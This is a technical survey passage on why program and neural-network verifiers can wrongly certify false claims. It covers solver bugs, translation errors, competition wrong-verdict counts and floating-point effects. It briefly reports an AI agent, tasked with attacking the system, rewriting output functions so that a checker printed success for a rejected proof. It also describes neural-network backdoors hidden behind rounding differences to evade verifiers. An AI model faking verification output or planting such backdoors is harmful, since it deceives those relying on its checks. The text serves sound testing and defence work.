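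Programs outside the standard sets remain much harder. VeriBMC solved 85 of 154 less restricted competition programs, which include arrays, nested loops and function calls. Loops that change their behaviour partway through are also difficult. Such a *multiphase* loop might add to a variable until a counter reaches a limit and then subtract from it, so its invariant usually needs a separate case for each phase. CLOVER, described in *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has the model write the cases one at a time and uses each counterexample to locate the case that needs repair. It solved 355 of 366 standard tasks but only 35 of 54 multiphase ones. The best previous system with a language model had solved 29 of the multiphase tasks, and the best conventional tool had solved 22.

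## Finding where a checker can be wrong

The soundness proofs for Lemur and the decision table assume that the checker never wrongly answers True. Real checkers are large programs, and people regularly find bugs in them that make a false claim pass. Most verifiers run several programs in sequence, each passing a new version of the claim to the next. A final answer of True holds for the program being checked only if each version of the claim is equivalent to the previous one or stronger.

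### The route from source code to verdict

A query to a typical deductive verifier goes through four stages:

1. The *front end* reads the source code and builds a model of the program, usually in an *intermediate verification language*, a small language designed for proofs. Dafny's front end translates into one named Boogie. Nagini, a verifier for Python, translates into one named Viper.
2. The *back end* turns the model into logical formulas, the *verification conditions*, which together imply the property.
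3. An SMT solver receives the negation of each condition and looks for values that satisfy it. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", no such values exist and the condition always holds.
4. A last piece of code collects the solver's answers and prints the verdict, which a script usually reads.

A solver's "satisfiable" answer is easier to check because it comes with values that a person can substitute into the formula, while "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect, as Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. A True verdict depends on "unsatisfiable", so a wrong "unsatisfiable" is both the more dangerous mistake and the harder one to notice. A wrong "satisfiable" usually only makes a proof fail when it should have succeeded.

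### A counter that wraps round

A 32-bit counter that adds 3 each round eventually wraps round to 2, as the previous section mentioned. The claim that it stays divisible by 3 is therefore false, but a small modelling error can turn it into a True:

```
uint32_t x = 0;
while (true) {
    assert(x % 3 == 0);
    x = x + 3;
}
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder. If a sum goes above 4,294,967,295, which is 2^32 − 1, the machine subtracts 2^32 and carries on.

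Suppose the front end models x as an ordinary integer with no upper limit. The assertion can serve as its own loop invariant, and the back end produces two conditions:

- 0 is divisible by 3.
- If x is divisible by 3, then so is x + 3.

For the second condition, the solver receives this text:

```
(declare-const x Int)
(assert (= (mod x 3) 0))
(assert (not (= (mod (+ x 3) 3) 0)))
(check-sat)
```

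The solver searches for an integer x that is divisible by 3 while x + 3 is not. None exists, so the solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable" and the verifier prints True.

On the machine, x reaches 4,294,967,295 after 1,431,655,765 rounds, and is still divisible by 3. The next addition gives 4,294,967,298, which is 2 more than 2^32, so x becomes 2 and the assertion fails. A compiled copy of the program would reach this failure within seconds. The checker missed it because its front end modeled x as an integer that never wraps around. Every later stage handled that model correctly.

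A correct front end would declare x as a string of 32 bits, for which addition wraps:

```
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (= (bvurem x #x00000003) #x00000000))
(assert (not (= (bvurem (bvadd x #x00000003) #x00000003) #x00000000)))
(check-sat)
```

This formula has exactly one solution, x = 4,294,967,295. The condition holds for the other 1,431,655,765 multiples of 3 in the range, so testing a million random multiples of 3 would almost certainly miss the exception.

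The counter that adds 4 stays divisible by 4 when it wraps, because it goes from 4,294,967,292 back to 0. A counter that starts at 0 and adds c stays divisible by c exactly when c divides 2^32, so only when c is a power of two. A front end with unlimited integers therefore gives the right answer for 4 and the wrong one for 3, 5, 6 and 7. The counters that add 3 and 4 are a quick test for any checker that is supposed to handle 32-bit arithmetic. It may return True or Unknown for the counter that adds 4, but it must not return True for the one that adds 3.

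An error at any other stage can certify the same false claim, even with a correct front end:

| Stage | Error | Effect on the counter that adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Models `uint32_t` as an unlimited integer | The conditions describe a counter that never wraps |
| Back end | Omits the condition for one round of the loop | Only "0 is divisible by 3" remains, and it is true |
| Solver | Answers "unsatisfiable" to the 32-bit formula | The solution 4,294,967,295 stays hidden |
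| Output | Prints the success message after a failed check | The right answer never reaches the user |
| Script | Reads the exit status of the wrong program | A rejected program enters the verified set |

Researchers have documented real errors at most of these stages.

### Errors in the translation

A front end has to translate everything in the source language, including its number types, objects and threads, into a much smaller intermediate language. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (Ling, Dardinier and colleagues, 2026) traces eight reported soundness bugs in three verifiers to mistakes in this translation. One of these bugs resembles the counter. VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs in Java, C and other languages, mapped `int` and `short` to the same type. A `short` usually has a much smaller range than an `int`, so a statement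 can be true of one and false of the other.

Other bugs on the list concern how a program's state changes. Nagini failed to pass on updates to static fields (variables shared by all objects of a class), so a proof could rely on a value that the program had already overwritten. VerCors treated an unreachable `send` statement as if it had handed over access to memory.

The remaining part of the work of Ling and colleagues concerns *separation logic*, a descendant of Hoare's logic for programs that share memory. In this logic, a piece of code may read or write a memory location only if it holds a *permission* for it. A full permission, written 1, allows writing. In many systems, any smaller positive fraction allows reading, and the fractions for one location can never add up to more than 1. Other systems count readers instead, with no limit on their number. Translating the second scheme into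 the first looks harmless, but it can certify a false program:

```
method m(x, y, z)
    requires one read permission each for x.f, y.f and z.f
{
    if (x == y && x == z) { assert(false); }
}
```

The assertion fails if a caller passes the same object three times, which counted permissions allow. Suppose the front end translates k read permissions into the fraction 1 − 1/2^k, so one read permission becomes 1/2. If x, y and z were the same object, the method would hold 3/2 of a permission for a single location. The intermediate language rules that out, so the verifier treats it as impossible for all three to be the same object and the `assert(false)` as unreachable. The program verifies because the translated precondition works like an `assume` that excludes real runs.

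Ling and colleagues trace the problem to the translation's failure to preserve addition. Translating two read permissions together gives 3/4, but translating each separately and adding the results gives 1. No fixed fraction avoids the problem, since a smaller one only requires more copies of the object. With 1/100 per reader, a method with 101 parameters would be enough to cause it. Two of the bugs in Prusti, a verifier for Rust, violated the same requirement. When a program passed one shared reference as two arguments, Prusti created two independent permissions for it.

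The opposite mismatch also causes trouble. In some source logics, a thread either owns a location or does not. If a method only reads the location, the front end may translate "owns it" as "holds some positive fraction of the permission", which lets the back end split a full permission in two. A thread that gives its only permission to another thread can then keep half and go on reading the location. The source logic has no half permissions, so it must reject the program, but the back end accepts the translation. Ling and colleagues define a condition that rules out such splits, and they use a proof assistant to prove that three translations meet all of their conditions. The proofs cover mathematical models of translations inspired by existing verifiers, but not the verifiers' own code, which could still depart from a sound design.

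Verus, the deductive verifier for Rust, also has front-end errors. Philipp lists three in the October 2026 version he used. Each lets an ordinary program prove a false statement without any command that switches checking off. Two involve types that refer to themselves. Suppose every value of a type T can contain a function that takes a T and returns true or false. Then someone can define a function g that takes a value t and returns the opposite of what t's own function returns for t. If t contains g, then g(t) is the opposite of g(t). Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so verifiers have to reject such types. Verus checks for them, but the check misses a self-reference that runs through an *associated type*, a kind of named placeholder in Rust interfaces. The third error is in a tool that evaluates expressions. It treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal, and this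 false equation is also enough to prove any statement.

For all three errors, z3, the SMT solver that Verus uses, correctly returns "unsatisfiable", because the formulas it receives have no solution. Checking the solver's work more carefully would not expose the errors, just as it would not expose the missing wrap-round in the counter.

### Wrong answers from solvers

Sometimes the formula is right and the solver's answer is wrong. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a case that the team met while testing its own verifier, NAVe. NAVe checks *zero-knowledge* programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Such programs do arithmetic modulo a very large prime number, and NAVe sends its formulas to the solver cvc5. The team reduced the problem to one equation:

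2a + b = 4

The equation 2a + b = 4 has many solutions, such as a = 2 and b = 0, but cvc5 returned "unsatisfiable". The solver has a shortcut for sums that represent binary numbers. If a and b were binary digits, 2a + b would be at most 3, so the sum could not be 4. But nothing in the formula required a and b to be binary digits. The code did check for this, but only after the shortcut had returned its result. The fix moved six lines, and the cvc5 developers merged it on 27 February 2026.

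NAVe proves a property by using cvc5 to search for values that break it. If cvc5 wrongly reported that there were none, NAVe could have declared a faulty program safe, as could any other verifier that relied on the same part of cvc5.

Philipp's examples, from November 2026, are just as small. In its default configuration, z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for the problem of finding a set B that lies inside {0, 1, 2, 3}, contains 0, and has four elements when united with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions. With a non-default option, z3 also failed to find a whole number x between −4 and 4 for which dividing by 5 and then by 2 gives something other than 0. x = −1 works, because under the standard for SMT solvers, −1/5 is rounded down to −1 and then −1/2 is rounded down to −1.

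clasp, a solver for logic programs made of rules, reported that a two-rule program had no solution when it had two. The cause was a simplification that deleted an option from a rule whenever the same option also appeared among the rule's conditions. In another case, the same error led clasp to announce a best solution that was not the best.

Other solvers had bugs in their own front ends, which process the input before any reasoning starts. SMT formulas can contain local definitions such as "let a be 5 and let b be a". Under the standard, both definitions take effect at once, so the a in "let b be a" is the outer a. Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for bit-strings, used the new a instead, though Bitwuzla did so only when the first definition contained another one. A formula that required b to be 0 then became 5 = 0, and Boolector answered "unsatisfiable", although setting the outer a to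 0 solves it. Sundance, a new solver for program verification, ignored the commands that withdraw an earlier assertion. Given x = 1, a withdrawal, and then x = 2, it reported a contradiction.

A solver bug affects a verifier only if the verifier produces formulas that trigger it. Philipp found that Verus never uses z3's finite sets or the non-default options, so the z3 errors could not have affected its verdicts. The usual way of preparing programs for clasp also avoids the faulty simplification, but people who write clasp's input format by hand, or generate it with other tools, could run into it. NAVe did reach the cvc5 error while checking ordinary programs.

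Maintainers fixed many of these bugs quickly. Philipp sent his reports on 18 November. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both of the bugs reported to them, and z3's developers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. Bitwuzla's current version no longer has the error with local definitions. Boolector's developers have retired it, so a system that still uses it will keep the bug. The record of a verdict should therefore include the solver's version, so that people can find and rerun the affected checks when someone reports a bug.

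### Errors after the solver has answered

The code that prints the verdict is short, and few people think to test it. Philipp had AI agents write a set of checkers for solver answers and prove them correct with Verus. At first, the proofs covered the checking but not the printing. When he swapped the calls that end the program with success and with failure, the altered checker still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every input it rejected. All six hand-made errors of this kind passed verification. Philipp then extended the proofs to the choice of exit call, and Verus rejected all 23 errors in the next set.

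The proofs did not cover the functions that print text to the screen. One AI agent, told to attack the system, changed these functions so that a hidden setting replaced the printed line. The altered checker then printed its success message for a rejected proof, while its *exit status*, the number a program returns to whatever started it, still signalled failure. A script that read the printed text instead of the exit status would have accepted the proof.

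The exit status can also mislead. In two measurements from the same project, the measuring script sent the checker's output through a second program and read that program's exit status instead of the checker's. The checker therefore seemed to report success on bad input, although it had returned the correct failure code both times. Anyone who connects a language model to a verifier can make this mistake in one line of code, and the easiest way to find it is to test with a program that the checker should reject.

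### Running random programs

Testing a verifier for soundness requires programs whose correct verdict is already known. In *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) obtained these verdicts by running the programs. They wrote exact rules for executing a small part of the language used by the verifier Boogie, generated three million random programs, and compared Boogie's verdict on each program with the result of running it. Boogie would be unsound if it verified a program that failed an assertion when run. They found no such case.

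The number of programs that could have revealed one is much smaller than three million. A million of the programs were built only to follow the grammar, and nearly all of those used undeclared variables. Another million declared their variables, but nearly all of them mixed up numbers and truth values. Boogie rejects both kinds before it tries to prove anything. Of the remaining programs, most failed an assertion when run. Over all three million, 667,408 did so, and only these could have produced a wrong True:

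| Result of running the program | Boogie verified it | Boogie reported a failure | Boogie timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without error | 6,981 | 349 | 0 |
| Failed an assertion | 0 | 667,397 | 11 |
| Entered a provably endless loop | 258,808 | 64,998 | 15 |
| Still running after 100,000 steps | 1,223 | 480 | 0 |

The zero in the second row is informative because Boogie also verified about 80 per cent of the programs that finished or looped forever without an error. A verifier that rejected everything would have the same zero. The 65,347 correct programs that Boogie rejected are failures of completeness. It had no loop invariants to work with, and a failed proof means Unknown.

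Suppose Boogie wrongly verifies a fraction p of the failing programs that this generator produces. The chance of seeing no error in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. For n = 667,397, 3/n is about 1 in 220,000, so the experiment is good evidence that the error rate on programs of this kind is lower than that.

However, these programs are unusual in that they have a single procedure, no arrays, no `assume` statements, no quantifiers ("for every i") and mostly only one or two variables. Losavio and colleagues note that solver bugs tend to need specially shaped formulas, which random generation is unlikely to produce, and that Boogie's own translation makes it even harder to get a particular formula to the solver. The figure of 1 in 220,000 also can't serve as an error rate for a language model that keeps submitting candidates until one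 passes, because its candidates don't come from this generator.

The experiment would also have missed both ways a verifier can be wrong about the wrapping counter. The counter fails only after more than a billion rounds, far beyond the limit of 100,000 steps, so the comparison would have been inconclusive (the last row of the table). Also, integers in Boogie have no upper limit. If a front end translates the C program into Boogie without modeling the wrapping, the resulting Boogie program is correct, and Boogie is right to verify it. Finding the translation error requires a test that starts from the C program.

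According to *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman, 2026), XDsmith tests Dafny by generating Dafny programs together with specifications, so that the correct verdict is known in advance. Because the tests start from the source language, they can reveal a wrong True whether the fault is in Dafny's front end, in Boogie or in the solver.

Nauta and colleagues used *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or altered inputs, to find inputs that crash a verifier. Crashes are easier to recognise than wrong verdicts because nobody needs to know the right verdict. The team found, for example, that VerCors could not read C++ names made up entirely of the letters u and l. They also found three problems, two of them new, in VeriFast, a verifier for C and Java, and none in Dafny. In their measurements on VerCors, they switched off the back end to test only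 VerCors's own code, so no solver ran. Their work makes verifiers more dependable, but it was not meant to find unsoundness, and a verifier that never crashes can still certify incorrect programs. If a system counts every crash as Unknown, a crash wastes time but does not lead it to accept a wrong answer.

### Fuzzing solvers and comparing them

The tests that have exposed the most unsoundness target solvers directly. Philipp, citing 2020 work by Winterer, Zhang and Su, reports that fuzzing solvers has found dozens of soundness bugs, most of them in z3. Fuzzing for soundness again requires knowing the right answer, and one way to know it is to choose a solution first and then write a formula that it satisfies. For example, if several statements are all true of B = {0, 1, 2, 3}, a formula requiring all of them is satisfiable, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

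*Differential testing* means giving the same input to two or more programs and looking for disagreements, so it doesn't require a known answer. Philipp found the errors in z3, clasp, Boolector and Bitwuzla by comparing solvers with cvc5, with his own verified checkers, and with exhaustive search on small problems. The problem about the set B has only sixteen candidates, so a simple program can try them all. The comparisons also exposed errors in three programs that check solvers' proofs (discussed in "Asking the solver for a certificate").

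When two sides disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In one comparison of how bit-strings are converted into floating-point numbers, z3 differed from the published standard on 12,867 inputs. Philipp attributed the fault to the standard's wording and followed the standard's intended meaning.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because two checkers can make the same mistake. Boolector and Bitwuzla both misread local definitions, and two of Boolector's developers also wrote Bitwuzla. A tester who compared only these two could have seen them agree on a wrong answer. Two verifiers that model machine numbers as unlimited integers will likewise agree that the counter stays divisible by 3. The comparison is more informative if the checkers have different authors and use different methods, and most informative if one of them runs the program being checked or tries every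 value.

Differences in how two programs read their input can be as serious as differences in how they reason. In Philipp's system, one component checks that a formula matches the program, and another checks that the formula has no solution. A reviewer constructed a symbol that the two components split into words differently. Each accepted what it had read, so the system certified a false claim. The first component had reported full success throughout, and three earlier reviews had found other faults in its rules. After the repair, Philipp compared how the two components read a million random inputs and a million altered ones, and found no differences.

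### Testing the tests

A test suite that finds no errors may be weak. *Mutation testing* measures how good the tests are by planting small errors and counting how many the tests catch. One part of Philipp's system reads formulas about bit-strings and floating-point numbers. AI agents wrote both this part and its tests, all of which passed. When Philipp planted 18 errors in it, the tests missed 15. Three of those would have made the system unsound, including one that made it read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". Catching all 18 took 101 new tests.

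Philipp also used planted errors to test Verus itself. He made 500 small changes to programs that Verus had verified, such as swapping a plus for a minus or removing a statement. Of the 492 changed programs that still compiled, Verus rejected 396. Verus accepted the other 96, and each was a possible soundness error, so an AI agent examined them all. In 32 cases, the changed program only rejected more inputs, which its specification allowed. Others had no useful specification to violate, behaved exactly as before, or had changes in parts that the proofs did not need to cover. None pointed to a bug in how Verus generates its conditions.

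Yet this was the same version of Verus that has the three known front-end bugs. The planted errors altered ordinary code, and none of the programs used the unusual types or expressions that trigger those bugs. The clean result was accurate for the features the programs used but gave no evidence about the others. To test a particular verifier, a builder should therefore plant errors in programs that resemble the ones the language model will submit, including the same number types, data structures and specification features.

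### Counting wrong verdicts in competition

SV-COMP tests whole verifiers on C programs with expected verdicts, so an error at any stage can show up as a wrong verdict. It is also one of the few places where many tools run on the same large collection of programs. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) describes 62 verifiers and 33,353 tasks with C programs. A verifier loses 32 points for a wrong True, which cancels the points from sixteen correct proofs.

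The penalty can be larger in the overall ranking. Beyer and Strejček explain that the organisers divide a tool's score in each category by the number of tasks there, so that large categories don't dominate, and then multiply the sum by the average category size. If the average category has 500 tasks, one wrong proof in a category of 50 lowers the overall score by 320 points. A single modelling error that affects a small, specialised category can cancel the points from hundreds of correct answers elsewhere, so developers have a strong reason to make their tools return Unknown for programs with features they do not fully support.

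In 2026, UAutomizer produced three wrong proofs, and CPAchecker and Goblint produced none. These low counts should be compared with the number of faulty programs, since a tool can wrongly answer True only on those. Proving correct programs shows that a tool does not reject everything, but adds no evidence that its True answers are sound.

The competition also counts only wrong verdicts, so it misses wrong reasoning that reaches the right verdict. A verifier that ignored wrapping would still earn its 2 points for the counter that adds 4. For many tasks, a tool that answers True must also supply a *correctness witness*, a file with information such as loop invariants that another tool can use to confirm the result. But the 2026 rules required no witness for several kinds of program, including those in the categories for arrays, floating-point numbers and memory safety. For those programs, a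 True counts as correct if it matches the expected verdict.

People supply the expected verdicts and can get them wrong. Teams may dispute a task after seeing the results, and the organisers exclude from scoring any task that has to be changed after the collection is frozen. Some disputes are hard to avoid because C has no generally accepted formal definition that settles what every program means. Beyer and Strejček call such definitions "painfully missing" for both C and Java. The 2026 competition therefore tried out 254 tasks in SV-LIB, a new format with a precise formal meaning. One of the three SV-LIB categories consists of programs translated from C, and details such as 32-bit wrapping must still be translated correctly before the program reaches the verifier.

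## When the thing checked, the proof or the checker is a neural network

In the systems described so far, a neural network proposes candidates and ordinary software checks them. A network may also be the thing checked, such as one that classifies images or steers an aircraft. It may be part of the proof, as when a robot's stability proof relies on a function that a network computes. In some systems, the checker is itself a language model. A sound checker can prove facts about an image classifier and can test a learned stability function like any other candidate, but a language model used as the checker has only an error rate and can't guarantee that its verdicts are correct.

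### Proving that a network is robust

The simplest kind of neural network is a program without loops. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, most commonly *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry", and picks the class with the highest score.

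Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier change its answer, so verifiers most often check *local robustness*. A network f that assigns an input x₀ to class y is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if f_y(x) > f_k(x) for every other class k and every input x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, where f_k(x) is the score f gives class k. The gap between f_y(x) and the highest other score is the *margin*, so robustness means that the margin stays above 0 for all these inputs. For images, ε might be 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

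A robustness proof covers one image, x₀, and its near neighbours. It shows only that the network gives them all the same answer, so it can hold even if the network misclassifies x₀.

Most verifiers work by computing bounds. Suppose that x can lie anywhere between −2 and 2 and the margin is

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5

The first term is never smaller than the second, so the margin is always at least 0.5. A verifier that bounds each term separately ignores this relationship. It finds that the first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so its lower bound on the margin is 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5, and it returns Unknown. If the verifier splits the range into −2 to 0, 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, the same calculation gives a margin of at least 0.5 on every piece, which completes the proof. This method is called *branch and bound*. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust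 Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses paired terms like these to make hard test cases, since a large network can contain thousands of such pairs.

With enough time, some of these methods are complete, including the one in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017).

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most network verifiers prove statements about real numbers, while the network runs in *floating-point* arithmetic. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

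SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. At x = 15 it gives 15/16, or exactly 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but that lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers and is rounded up to 16.00000381. The division then gives 0.93749994, which is less than the value at x = 15. So a correct proof that SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers doesn't hold for a program that computes it in 32-bit arithmetic.

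Researchers soon showed that an attacker could exploit such differences. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes an efficient way to find inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims about a network that someone else trained. Jia and Rinard also built networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that triggered numerical errors in the optimisation solver on which some verifiers rely, and showed how to hide a *backdoor*, a dormant change of behaviour, behind such an error.

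Neither attack ruled out that more careful verifiers would be safe, since many of them round every bound outwards so that the bounds always contain the real-number result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the real-number result is still the wrong thing to bound. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

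A four-term sum is enough to demonstrate the problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, while 16,777,216 + 2 is exact. Now consider:

1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

Adding from left to right gives 2. If another machine adds the large number to the first 1, then adds the second 1, and subtracts last, both ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that works from left to right computes the bounds [2, 2], which contain the true sum but not the other machine's result of 0.

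Szász and colleagues added longer sums of this kind to a handwritten-digit classifier, so that an unexpected result changed its answers. When active, this backdoor cut the classifier's accuracy from 98.11 per cent to 0.11 per cent. They ran the networks with order-based backdoors in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the networks, and counted a backdoor as missed if a verifier declared any of 100 test images robust.

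| What the backdoor detects | Where it became active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | At the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version never activated in practice, so it exposes a flaw in the verifiers only if their guarantees are meant to cover every possible order. The precision backdoor is more worrying because switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic is routine. Both require someone to build the network to deceive. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so the danger is greatest where the proved margin is close to 0.

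Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound when the deployed system always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. A claim that a deployed network is "verified" should therefore name the number format, the hardware and the software library.

Another approach is to translate the network into C and give it to an ordinary software verifier, which models floating-point numbers bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight competition tools of this kind, including CPAchecker and UAutomizer, on 912 tasks ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11 per cent of the tasks and a wrong one on 3 per cent. About one in five of the verdicts they reached was wrong, a far higher rate than the same tools have on ordinary C programs.

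Counterexamples can also stop working after translation to C. Manino and colleagues took properties that network verifiers had refuted, converted them, and replayed the counterexamples on the C code. For 2 of the 208 properties, none of the known counterexamples still worked.

### Planting counterexamples to catch false proofs

Apart from floating-point effects, network verifiers have ordinary bugs, and a false proof is hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between network verifiers since 2020, long counted a tool's reported proof as correct if no other tool found a counterexample.

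*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 case in which the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a set of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. None of the competitors could refute any of the proofs, but they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

SoundnessBench consists of networks with deliberately planted counterexamples. These must be hard to find, because most verifiers first run an *adversarial attack*, a quick search for inputs that lower the margin, and a counterexample found at that stage would not test the proof method. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained each network towards two conflicting goals: misclassifying the planted input by a narrow margin, and correctly classifying the inputs that attacks kept finding nearby. They then ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 random starts and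 5,000 steps from each, and discarded any planted counterexample it found. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

Any claimed proof for one of these 206 cases must be false. Three verifiers made such claims:

- α,β-CROWN, the winner of recent competitions, and NeuralSAT each "proved" robustness for some networks that average neighbouring values. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools certified all nine cases in one of their two modes.
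- The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of 30 cases across two vision transformers and one network with a smooth activation function.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both tools used to compute bounds. The library treated averaging windows as if they never overlapped, but in these networks they did. Until the developers fixed it, the two tools, like Boolector and Bitwuzla, could return the same wrong answer. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false claims on the networks they supported. On most of the other networks, no tool produced any false claims.

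Troxell and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and built 225 cases that are robust by construction. One of their methods puts this function in front of a network:

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

It equals t for every x between a and b, so any network behind it, however large, receives a constant input and must give a constant answer. Several of the five verifiers tested nevertheless returned False on some robust cases. Most of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the radius was 99.9 per cent of the largest safe one. An optimisation solver computed that largest radius, so the labels for those cases depend on the solver's accuracy. A separate test with cases known not to be robust exposed a more serious bug. One popular verifier mishandled properties that contain "or" and returned True when the correct answer was False. Its developers have since fixed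 the bug.

### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct True or False and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so answering gains points on average only when the answer is more than about 94 per cent likely to be right, as in SV-COMP. Deciding which answers are wrong has proved harder than setting the penalty. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one counting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly and the other with a tolerance of 0.000001.

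*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that this tiny tolerance raised the count of wrong answers from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. Each tool's count of accepted proofs fell by as much as its count of wrong answers rose, so the additional wrong answers were proofs that the stricter rule had accepted.

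Under the 2026 rules, the organisers run every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and the input must lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't invalidate another tool's proof.

Under these rules, 8 of the 13 tools had at least one wrong result on the 3,373 properties of the main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report:

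| Tool | Overall place | Properties solved | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

NNV (fifth place), Bright (seventh) and n2v (eighth) had no wrong results. The last column combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so it overstates the risk for anyone who relies only on True verdicts. Agate's developer, for instance, attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. The errors were also concentrated, with all of NeuralSAT's coming from two of the 24 groups of properties (86 from a set of sentence classifiers and 8 from a new edition of SoundnessBench).

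Low counts need the same caution, because some groups are unlikely to reveal a false proof. The 2026 competition reused the vision transformers from 2023, and ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may well be correct, but the designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they acknowledge that the set may not reveal unsoundness. The 2026 results don't show whether any of ACT's 200 proofs are false, like Marabou's false proofs in 2023.

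Vibecheck is unusual because an AI system wrote it. Its developers used the coding agent Claude Code over two months. The finished tool is ordinary code that follows fixed rules, not a learned checker, so people can inspect, test and repair it like any other verifier.

### A network as the proof

A network can also supply the main part of a proof about some other system. Suppose engineers want to show that a machine always settles at its target state. Simulations cover only some starting states and a limited time, whereas a *Lyapunov function* V covers every starting state. It assigns a number to each state, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. V must be 0 at the target, be positive everywhere else, and fall with every step the machine takes.

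Consider a system with a single number as its state, which halves at every step:

x(t+1) = x(t)/2

The candidate V(x) = x² works. After one step its value is x²/4, so it has fallen by 3x²/4, which is positive unless x is 0. After t steps, V is its starting value divided by 4^t, so V and x both approach 0.

For a walking robot or a drone, nobody can simply guess such a function, so researchers train a network to compute V. Training can only make the conditions hold at the states in the training sample, and a checker has to cover the rest. The two work in a loop:

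1. The learner fits V to a sample of states.
2. The checker searches the whole region of interest for a state at which one of the conditions fails.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and trains again. If the checker proves that there is none, V is a valid proof for that region.

Suppose the loop runs on the halving system with a learner that can only produce functions of the form V(x) = x² + bx and begins with b = 1. The checker returns x = −0.5, where V is −0.25 and should be positive. The learner retrains and offers b = 0.2, which makes V positive at −0.5. The checker then returns x = −0.1, where V is −0.01. For any b other than 0, V is negative at x = −b/2, so the learner could keep shrinking b forever without reaching a valid function.

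One fix is to exclude a small interval around the target, such as all x between −0.01 and 0.01. Then b = 0.005 passes both conditions on the rest of the region. The result is weaker, because it shows that the state reaches the small interval but not that it settles at 0.

A *barrier function* B proves safety in a similar way. It is at most 0 on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state, and no single step takes the system from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. If the halving system starts between −1 and 1, and states beyond −2 or 2 are unsafe, then B(x) = x² − 2 meets all three conditions. The statement B ≤ 0 is a loop invariant for a program that repeats the system's step forever. As with the invariants that language models propose, the guarantee comes entirely from the check, regardless of how the network learned B.

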